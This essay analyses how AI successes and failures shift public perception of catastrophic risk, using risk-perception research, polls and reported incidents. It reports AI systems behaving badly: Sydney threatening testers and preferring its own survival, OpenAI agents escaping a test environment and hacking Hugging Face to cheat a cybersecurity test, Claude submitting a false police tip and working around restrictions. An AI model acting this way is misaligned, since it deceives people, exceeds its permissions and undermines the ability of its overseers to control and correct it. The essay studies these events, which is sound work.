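# How demonstrations of AI success and failure shift public perception of catastrophic risk

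## What counts as a demonstration, and how perceived risk is measured

Public perception of catastrophic AI risk means what ordinary people believe about the chance that artificial intelligence will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Psychologists call such beliefs perceived risk, to distinguish them from expert estimates. Most of the public does not follow the technical arguments and learns about AI largely from demonstrations, which are publicly visible events, staged or not, that show what an AI system can do, cannot do, or does against its makers' wishes. Researchers disagree about how demonstrations affect perceived risk of catastrophe, including whether they raise or lower it.

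Two events from 2026 illustrate the range of demonstrations. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The next day Lean's maintainers certified it as correct in a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of volunteers had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Many newspaper readers learned of the proof from the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), published some hours before the certification.

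The failure was much smaller. On July 18 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case, though it had none. The police learned of this only in October, when Anthropic told them, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it was marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

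It is unclear what a reader of both stories should conclude about catastrophe. The proof harmed nobody, and people checked it thoroughly before relying on it, which suggests the technology is well supervised. But if only a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, the proof is evidence that such an AI is nearer. The false tip did almost no damage and took no great skill. However, the model did something on a real website that neither its makers nor the police wanted, and the police didn't hear about it for more than eleven weeks.

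### Successes, competence failures and control failures

Competence failures and control failures should be considered separately when studying beliefs about catastrophe, though newspapers tend to group them together. In a competence failure, an AI system gets wrong something it was meant to do, such as counting the letters in a word. In a control failure, it does something its makers or users did not want, whether or not it does it skilfully. For example, an agent that gets round a restriction to finish its job may still do the job well.

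Competence failures and control failures could push beliefs about catastrophic risk in opposite directions. A competence failure suggests that AI is weaker than its promoters claim, which makes a takeover harder to imagine. A control failure suggests that people cannot reliably direct these systems, which matters more the stronger the systems become. Control failures can also be evidence of ability. Anthropic described most of the incidents it disclosed in October as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given, which takes some resourcefulness.

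Some real events fit more than one category. A reader could see the Philadelphia tip as a control failure, because a machine misled the police, or as a competence failure, because a bot filled in the wrong form and the spam filter caught it. The Associated Press grouped it with other cases of models acting in unintended ways, which suggests a control failure, but a different headline could have presented the same facts as a joke.

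Successes have the same problem. In August, three months before the proof, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The attempt did improve a longstanding lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that behave as the hypothesis requires. Scientific American reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, but it also quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who thought the AI had found a real new idea. A reader who remembered only the failure would have had an accurate picture of Claude's limits for about three months. Competence failures go out of date quickly, but the beliefs people form from them may last longer.

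### Dread and the unknown

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the magnitude of its consequences, so by their measure a false tip that nobody read hardly counts as a risk. Most people's idea of risk is broader, and such a tip can still trouble them. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) examined how hazards interact with psychology, social institutions and culture to try to explain why events that experts assess as minor often provoke strong public concern.

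The standard psychological account of perceived risk comes from the American psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarised a decade of work in *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and his colleagues used what they called the psychometric method, asking people to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on a series of scales. The scales covered such things as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the effects are immediate, whether scientists understand the hazard, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis can compress them into a few underlying dimensions, two of which accounted for most of the variation.

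Dread risk combines dread with a perceived lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable, and poorly understood by science, and whose harm is delayed. Reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. Microwave ovens counted as unknown but not dreaded, and handguns were roughly the reverse.

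Dread predicted lay opinion better than the other dimension did. People judged hazards that scored higher on dread to be riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely. A repeat of the 1978 study almost 40 years later, with a diverse group of US residents, found practically the same rank order of risks and the same two dimensions, with dread mattering more than before.

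AI did not appear on Slovic's list, so its position has to be inferred. Catastrophic AI that escapes human control would plausibly sit close to reactor accidents, high on both dimensions. People would not have chosen the risk and could not control it, everyone would share the consequences, and the technology is new and poorly understood even by specialists. A chatbot that drafts emails belongs elsewhere, because its user chose it, sees its mistakes at once and can stop using it. A survey question about "AI" may bring either to mind, and a demonstration probably affects the answer partly by making people think of one of them. An agent that ignores a restriction fits the dread end of the scale, since loss of control is part of dread, while an arithmetic mistake fits the familiar chatbot.

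Across gene technology, nuclear energy and other fields, people who see a technology as more useful tend to see it as safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) takes this pattern as background for comparing how the public and academic experts rate AI. If the same holds for catastrophic risk, a spectacular AI success might calm people even as it showed them a more powerful machine. But the pattern concerns general ratings of risk and benefit, and it does not settle what people think about human extinction, because they can easily admire a tool and also fear it.

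### What survey questions measure

Rating scales are useful for comparing hazards, and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies them to AI in this way. Most evidence on public opinion about AI catastrophe instead comes from polls, which measure at least four different things.

The most common measure of perceived risk is worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still be very concerned about it.

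The word "risk" suggests an estimated probability, but pollsters seldom ask for a number and instead offer words such as "moderate." Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a US poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. One respondent may use "moderate" to mean a one-in-fifty chance and another to mean one in three. News coverage adds to the confusion by treating perceived risk as fear. On the same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a similar figure as fear, although a person can see a moderate risk without feeling very afraid.

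Priority questions make people choose between concerns. The fullest version asks them to rank AI against nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and someone who worries about all four may still rank AI last. Quinnipiac asked a narrower question, whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) or autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The two findings are compatible, because a majority can worry about AI acting on its own while only a third worry about it more than about malicious humans.

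Support for policy is an even less direct measure of belief in catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of the sample backed the standards without that concern, presumably because they worried about scams, jobs or privacy. While 38% were very concerned about survival, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. At least some of the most worried respondents therefore preferred a milder course, perhaps the slower pace that 47% chose. An event could change one of these measures without changing the others.

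Survey results can depend on how a question is worded, even when the subject stays the same. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser of Our World in Data (2026) compares five US surveys, all with randomly recruited respondents. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and offered a middle answer between "more concerned than excited" and its opposite. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. The negative shares were similar, at 52% for Pew and 55% for Quinnipiac. But 9% were positive in Pew's survey and 34% in Quinnipiac's, so negative answers led by 43 points in the first and 21 in the second.

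Part of the difference surely comes from the middle answer, which 37% of Pew's respondents chose. That can't explain all of it, because one question asked about a feeling and the other about a prediction, and the polls also differed in date and method. Still, it would be badly wrong to conclude from Pew's June figure and Quinnipiac's March figure that enthusiasm for AI had collapsed in three months. Comparisons over time are safe only when the same pollster repeats the same question and finds respondents the same way.

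How pollsters recruit respondents can greatly affect the results. Roser left out polls from opt-in online panels, which anyone may join, citing one that found 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the question to its randomly recruited panel.

Questions about extinction have a similar problem. Quinnipiac used soft wording, asking about "future" systems that could "potentially threaten" survival. YouGov, whose respondents come from an opt-in panel, asked about AI causing the end of humanity. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, both below Quinnipiac's 73% for the whole adult population. Roser describes the 73% as people who believe "there is a risk" to human survival, which is fair as long as the risk may be tiny. It would be wrong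 to say that 73% of Americans expect AI to threaten humanity, or think it likely.

### Two beliefs behind one answer

Even a perfectly worded question about catastrophe would have a further difficulty, because the answer depends on at least two beliefs. One is about power: will AI ever become capable enough to do such damage? The other is about danger: if it does, how likely is a disaster? A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, multiplies them:

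perceived chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes very powerful × chance of disaster if it does

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of very powerful AI and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, their perceived chance of catastrophe is 5%. They may react to news of an AI blunder in several ways.

| Reaction to the blunder | Chance AI becomes very powerful | Chance of disaster if it does | Perceived chance of catastrophe |
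|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5% |
| "It is not as clever as they say" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4% |
| "They cannot control it" | 0.50 | 0.14 | 7% |
| Both at once | 0.40 | 0.14 | 5.6% |

In the last row, the person's belief about power has fallen by a fifth and their belief about danger has risen by two-fifths, but their overall estimate has only moved from 5% to 5.6%. An ordinary poll would miss that change, especially one that asks whether people are "somewhat" or "very" concerned. The two changes can also cancel exactly. With the power belief at 0.40, a danger belief of 0.125 brings the estimate back to 5%. So if a poll stays flat after a widely reported failure, people may have ignored the event, or they may have learned two things from it that offset each other. Separate questions about power and danger could distinguish these explanations, but a single question about catastrophe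 cannot.

The same arithmetic applies to a feat. The Riemann proof should raise people's belief that AI is powerful. It might also lower their belief that AI is dangerous, because a useful and well-checked machine looks safe, but that would have to be tested.

The model gives no weight to disasters that people might cause with ordinary AI, even though more Americans worry about human misuse than about autonomous agents. Most people also don't estimate two probabilities and multiply them. In Slovic's account, dread responds to lack of control and the scale of the possible harm, and someone who feels it strongly may not be thinking about likelihood at all. The model does capture that "AI is feeble" and "AI is out of hand" are separate beliefs, and that a single news story can strengthen both.

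Research and public argument offer three competing views of how demonstrations affect perceived risk. The first is that failures reassure people, because each visible blunder makes powerful AI seem further off, while successes alarm them by making it seem closer. The second is that failures alarm people, who take a small loss of control as a sign of worse to come, while successes make AI look reliable. The third is that people discount both, and their beliefs about catastrophe depend mainly on other things, such as trust, politics and what they already thought.

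## The view that failures reassure and successes alarm

People may judge how dangerous AI is mainly by how powerful it looks, since a catastrophe would require an extremely capable system. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" makes catastrophe seem remote, and a machine that proves a famous theorem makes it seem closer. Judging the danger this way is sensible, because few people can examine an AI system themselves and its visible successes and failures are the best evidence they have.

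On this view, demonstrations change people's beliefs about how powerful AI will become, but not about how dangerous powerful AI would be. If a feat raised the chance of very powerful AI from 50% to 80% in the mind of the person who started at 5%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 8%. If a blunder lowered that chance to 30%, their estimate would fall to 3%.

If failures reassure people, a warning shot, meaning a limited AI harm or near miss, may not persuade the public of a larger danger in the way some expect. The earliest accidents will probably involve fairly weak systems, and they may leave people feeling safer.

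### Sydney

A well-known candidate for a warning shot came in February 2023, when Microsoft gave testers a version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like a list of its rules, which he posted on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, it listed his public details correctly and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* quotes another line, in which the chatbot wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's.

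Other testers had similar experiences. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded the chatbot writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before it deleted the messages. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse. It compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Both reporters knew they were talking to software, but O'Brien called the experience deeply unsettling and Roose couldn't sleep that night, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023).

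Reactions to Bing's chatbot mixed alarm and amusement. BigDATAwire (2023) quoted The Verge's headline calling Bing an "emotionally manipulative liar" that people loved, followed by TIME's headline insisting it was no laughing matter. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, thought it might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far. Dazed (2023) joked that Bing was feeling insecure in the first week of a new job.

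Microsoft handled the episode as a product fault. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, it reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were a thumbs-up. It said that very long chats could "confuse the model" and that the chatbot sometimes copied its user's tone, though most people would never run into this. TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine 'confusion'* reported that Microsoft then capped chats at five turns a session and 50 a day. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that these were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers and that the company did not regret the release. Less than a week after the fixes, the Associated Press (2023) reported that Microsoft was bringing the chatbot to its phone apps, though users still had to join a waiting list.

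### Why a warning shot may not warn

About a year and a half later, the essayist Gwern Branwen used Sydney to argue that AI warning shots will not work. Branwen's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024) starts from the point that, by definition, nothing very bad happens in a warning shot. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire a warning shot, but the car keeps coming and they kill the people inside, people report it as a shooting rather than a warning shot.

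When an AI tries to deceive or threaten people and does no harm, it has usually failed because it lacked the skill. The attempt therefore looks amateurish or even adorable, like a small child coldly threatening to kill an adult. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into decent people. Branwen expects that the same scene would chill parents whose child might still lack self-control as a large, strong 30-year-old. People also laugh at AI systems, although nobody can offer a similar assurance about how those systems will develop.

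Next, the company patches the fault. Branwen thinks Microsoft's patches hid Sydney's behaviour without fixing anything fundamental, and points out that Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, could still produce the same persona when a user asked for it by name. By then the persona was no longer news. People had set Sydney's outbursts to music and turned them into memes, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Branwen compares this to the "normalization of deviance" that comes before many industrial accidents, in which small faults occur, nothing terrible follows, and staff who have reasons to carry on decide that the danger was overblown.

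At that point people can use the harmless incidents as evidence against the danger. Branwen sees the same reasoning about the Cold War, with people treating every near miss as another reason to think nuclear war was never going to happen. People who promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising very little, because they will only call an incident a warning shot if it has already convinced them.

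A sceptic could avoid this circularity by naming in advance an event that would change their mind, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside computer without permission. Branwen's definition also leaves out limited harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide, which people do not find funny. More importantly for public opinion, amusement and boredom would only leave people's beliefs unchanged, as the view that people discount demonstrations predicts. Incidents lower perceived risk only if people treat the lack of harm as proof of safety. Experiments on near misses have found that people sometimes do this and sometimes become more worried.

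The Sydney episode is weaker evidence than Branwen's confidence suggests. The jokes and memes show how some journalists and internet users reacted, but not what the public came to believe about catastrophe. Some observers took the episode as a warning. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot" and that he expected systems of this type to become existentially dangerous. Von Hagen, one of the people Sydney had threatened, was frightened about the long term but did not feel at risk yet, because the chatbot's abilities were limited.

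In *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*, published nearly three years after the Roose conversation, the mathematician Michael Edesess (2026) used the conversation as an example of exaggerated fear. He argued that the chatbot had learned from romance novels which words tend to follow a question about dark desires, so it had done exactly what its makers designed it to do. In his view, people who inferred a risk of extinction from such incidents did not understand the technology. Branwen had predicted that sceptics would end up citing Sydney as evidence, and Edesess did, although he based his argument on how chatbots work, not on the fact that nobody got hurt.

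### Errors as evidence that the fear is hype

Other writers argue from AI's mistakes. Letter-counting is still a favourite example, and TechRadar's *AI can write emails and summarize meetings* (2026) found that chatbots still sometimes gave wrong answers about "strawberry". The blog Moon of Alabama (2026) asked a chatbot how many times the letter "e" appears in the word, and the chatbot answered zero even though its reply had listed the letters. The blog concluded that such faults are part of the algorithm and that nobody can correct them. If that were true, today's errors would show a permanent limit on AI and would be a good reason to worry less.

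In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg asked Google's chatbot Gemini the question in his title, and it named several kinds of catastrophic risk. Steinberg reminded readers that "AI is often wrong" and suggested that humanity might die "crushed by incorrect information". The joke depends on the reader feeling that something so unreliable could hardly be deadly.

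Better-informed sceptics rely less on individual blunders. Their arguments multiplied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that machines were not yet superintelligent, though they presumably would be one day, and that they were not trying to take over. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that making current chatbots bigger will not be enough. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that tales of doom or utopia would always get more attention than an account of AI as "merely a useful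 tool and also a slop factory".

These writers also responded to a serious control failure that summer, when OpenAI agents in a supposedly sealed test reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Newport read the attack as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Ball, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, blamed the engineers, who had turned safeguards off and accidentally left the system a route to the internet. Hiltzik (2026) gave a similar explanation in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*. Blaming the engineers is a different argument from pointing to AI's errors, because an agent that can hack a company is clearly capable. Hiltzik was just as sceptical of AI's successes, noting that a mathematician had accused OpenAI of plagiarism over its solution of a famous problem in fluid dynamics, an accusation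 OpenAI denied.

AI errors are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. TechRadar explained that chatbots process text in chunks and do not see each letter, so a miscount is little evidence of what else they can do. Evidence from errors also goes out of date. One reader replied to Newport that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (*The Atlantic*, 2025) judged that AI had a long way to go before it could destroy humanity. It also reported a reply from Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said today's mistakes look small and correctable because AI is still "young and dumb", and that a much more powerful system's mistake could mean extinction.

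Columnists and bloggers may also have been sceptical before they went looking for mistakes. Their articles are good evidence that people find the argument persuasive enough to print, but poor evidence that an error ever changed anyone's mind. Experiments on how people infer ability from errors are a better way to test that.

### Feats that changed minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is at least one clear case of someone whose forecast moved after a run of successes. Until mid-2026 he thought superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes human experts generally, was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) brought that forward to 2030 at the latest, and possibly 2027. He called AI's progress in mathematics "a really important update". In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers.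 In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and about a month before the essay appeared one of them took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward.

Mathematics suits current AI because a computer can check whether an answer is right. Patel argued that much AI research has the same feature, since a new training method either produces a better model or does not, and that AI could therefore speed up its own development and go on to gain other abilities. Patel also cited evidence from inside the AI companies that this was already happening, so the argument did not rest on mathematics alone.

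The earlier, longer forecast also fits this view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalled arguing for a year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn on the job was holding them back. Superintelligence had seemed far off because of such weaknesses, until the models' feats made it seem near. But Patel's forecast is about when AI will become powerful, not how likely a catastrophe is once it does.

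Patel also follows AI far more closely than most of the public. He interviews the heads of AI companies, reads the technical literature and has helped pay for experiments on how models improve. Most people know at most that a computer solved a hard maths problem, and few would ask what that implies about the automation of AI research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel as saying that releasing ever more advanced models might become "super unpopular", but Patel goes on to talk about white-collar jobs, not extinction. Philip Ball, who is sceptical of extinction warnings, offers a little more support. His *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that Coxon's warning may have made such an impact because people were already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing.

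The American reaction to Sputnik is a better example of a feat alarming a whole country. On October 4, 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviets had atomic and hydrogen bombs and had tested an intercontinental missile that August, but this had not made a deep impression on them. The satellite was harmless, but it frightened them because they feared the Soviets could next orbit something larger with nuclear warheads on board. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett of the US Navy dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", which did little to calm people. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act to fund education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

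Sputnik shows that a visible success can alarm people more than a weapons test they have only read about. However, Americans in 1957 already regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy, so learning that it was more capable than they had thought was enough to alarm them. Many people are undecided about whether powerful AI would be hostile or uncontrollable, and AI's successes often come as useful products or scientific discoveries. The fear of Sputnik also led the United States to build faster, so even a public that finds AI's successes alarming might not want to slow down.

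### What the view predicts

If people fear AI more when it seems more powerful, belief in catastrophe should rise after a celebrated success, even without an accident, and fall after an embarrassing mistake. The view that failures alarm and successes reassure predicts the reverse. The view that people discount demonstrations predicts little change after either.

How people react to corrected mistakes should also help test this view. If a chatbot's bad arithmetic reassures people because it makes AI look weak, fixing it should make them more worried about catastrophe, whereas if the bad arithmetic alarms them, fixing it should calm them.

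The two views differ most on failures of control in which the AI also acts ineptly, such as the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. If people judge danger by how powerful an AI is, the Hugging Face attack should frighten them, but the false tip should leave them less worried about catastrophe, or at least no more worried. If they see any loss of control as a sign of worse to come, both incidents should frighten them.

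## The view that failures alarm and successes reassure

Most people can't judge how capable an AI system is, but they notice when its makers lose control of it. If people judge danger mainly by whether the makers have control, a failure should alarm them even if the system is weak, because a company that can't control a weak system gives them little reason to think it could control a strong one. Reliable everyday service should build trust for the same reason.

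On this view, demonstrations change people's beliefs about how dangerous powerful AI would be, not about whether it will arrive. The person who started with a 5% estimate of catastrophe put the chance of disaster at 10% if powerful AI arrives. If a failure doubled that chance to 20%, their overall estimate would rise to 10%. If years of uneventful use halved it to 5%, their overall estimate would fall to 2.5%.

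### Signal value

Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that an accident matters partly for its signal value, which is how far people take it as a sign of worse accidents to come, whatever damage it does itself. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains and know they sometimes crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause far more concern, because it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

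An invented example shows why this reasoning can be sensible. Suppose experts say a new kind of plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year, but someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts are wrong and the true figure is 20%. One accident raises the chance that the experts are wrong from 10% to about 69%, because an accident is 20 times as likely if they are wrong. The person's estimate of the chance of an accident the following year rises from about 3% to 14%, even if the first accident hurt nobody. Another train crash would barely change anyone's estimate of the risk of train crashes, because there are decades of records on how often they happen.

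The usual real-world example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. They listed events likely to have high signal value, with the message people might take from each. Four of these events have fairly close counterparts in AI, though Kasperson and colleagues did not propose the matches in the last column.

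| Event | Message people may take from it | Similar event in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous site | The managers are not in control | OpenAI's models leave their test environment (2026) |
| Officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic with a warning (2026) |
| Scientists dispute a study | The experts do not understand the hazard | Researchers disagree in public about extinction |
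| Regulators call a contaminant a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care who gets hurt | Microsoft plays down Sydney's threats as a handful of cases (2023) |

These events can cause alarm without killing anyone. Signal value explains less about competence failures. Chatbot users already expect mistakes, so a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word is more like a train crash than a reactor accident.

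### How a small event grows

Signal value is one part of a larger process that Kasperson and colleagues called the social amplification of risk. Information about an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, news media, campaigners, public agencies and friends, and the public interprets it and responds. The response has secondary effects on companies and laws, which may cause further reactions. Concern can grow or shrink along the way. Indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, for example, are serious, well-documented hazards that worried the public very little.

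The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how this might work for AI. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat on a cybersecurity test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and that the immediate consequences were limited. California and New York required disclosure only of AI incidents that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so no law obliged OpenAI to disclose the attack. These thresholds were based on the scale of possible damage, much as a risk analyst's would be, and did not include signal value.

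OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, and information about it spread quickly. Kasperson and colleagues thought that four features of information affect public concern: its volume, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations its words carry. Many people called the attack a "warning shot". The day after the disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the attack would finally bring regulation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked in TIME what to expect from much more powerful models if companies could not contain this one.

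Other commentators thought the public was getting the wrong message or ignoring the attack. An article in Lawfare argued that OpenAI had turned a crisis into publicity for the power of its models, though it did not accuse the company of staging the breach. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

The effect on the wider public is the hardest part to establish. In September, CBS News found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But Coxon had resigned by then, and a single poll taken after several events can't separate their effects.

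The effects on politics are easier to trace. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, described the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from a Democrat and a Republican that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that posed an unacceptable risk. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article on Lieu's website. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quoted three state lawmakers who called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026) reported that by October Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards.

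The effects also spread through the industry. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of a Swiss cheese that the authorities recalled because of bacteria. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* dismissed it as no substitute for government oversight. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

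Proposing a law is much easier than passing one. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Congress had only a remote chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not expect quick results. Politicians may also have been reacting to the attack itself or to each other rather than to frightened voters.

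The framework describes such a sequence better than it predicts one. It allows concern to grow or shrink at every stage, so it is consistent with both public panic and public indifference. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory could ever predict how the public would respond to a new risk.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that failures affect trust more than successes do, and called this the asymmetry principle. On this view, a company could not make up for an accident with a short run of good service.

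Slovic asked college students to imagine living near a large nuclear power plant and gave them 45 invented news items about its management. Some items were good news, such as a year without reported safety problems. Others were bad, such as officials covering up a potential problem. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

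Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Only one piece of good news did much to increase trust. It described a board of local citizens and environmentalists that monitored the plant and had the legal power to shut it down, which goes well beyond ordinary good management.

Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie happens at a particular time, while safe operation is a long series of days on which nothing goes wrong. Newspapers don't report that an AI agent stayed in its test environment. People also give bad events more weight once they hear of them, and tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. An employee who resigns to issue a warning may therefore be more convincing than a company that says its models are safe.

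Distrust also tends to sustain itself, because people who distrust an institution avoid contact that might change their minds and interpret its later actions with suspicion. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside investigators examine the evidence, which one might expect to build trust. Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release.

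The invented plant example suggests that some asymmetry would be reasonable even without these psychological effects. One accident raised the chance that the experts were wrong from 10% to 69%. A single year without an accident would have lowered it only from 10% to about 8%, and after the accident it would take roughly 14 quiet years to return to 10%. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but a rare accident is generally stronger evidence than a quiet year, because quiet years are common whether or not the plant is safe.

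### The case for preparing for warning shots

If people treat small failures as signs of worse to come, a warning shot could persuade the public and governments of the danger before a catastrophe happens. Early writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, doubted there would be much warning, because they thought a system clever enough to be dangerous would behave well until it was strong enough to overpower humans.

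Some writers on AI governance now think that limited failures are more likely than that argument suggests. Companies retrain and replace their models often, so a model that wanted to keep its present goals might not have time to wait until it was powerful, and might act early and clumsily instead. Its abilities may also be uneven, so that it is excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether it will be caught. And if AI improves gradually, there will be a longer period in which systems can cause trouble but not a catastrophe.

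These writers expect such failures to move governments because governments usually act on harm that has already happened. Politicians find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that has only been predicted. After a visible failure, they would be responding to an event rather than a forecast, which could make mandatory oversight or even a pause politically possible. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

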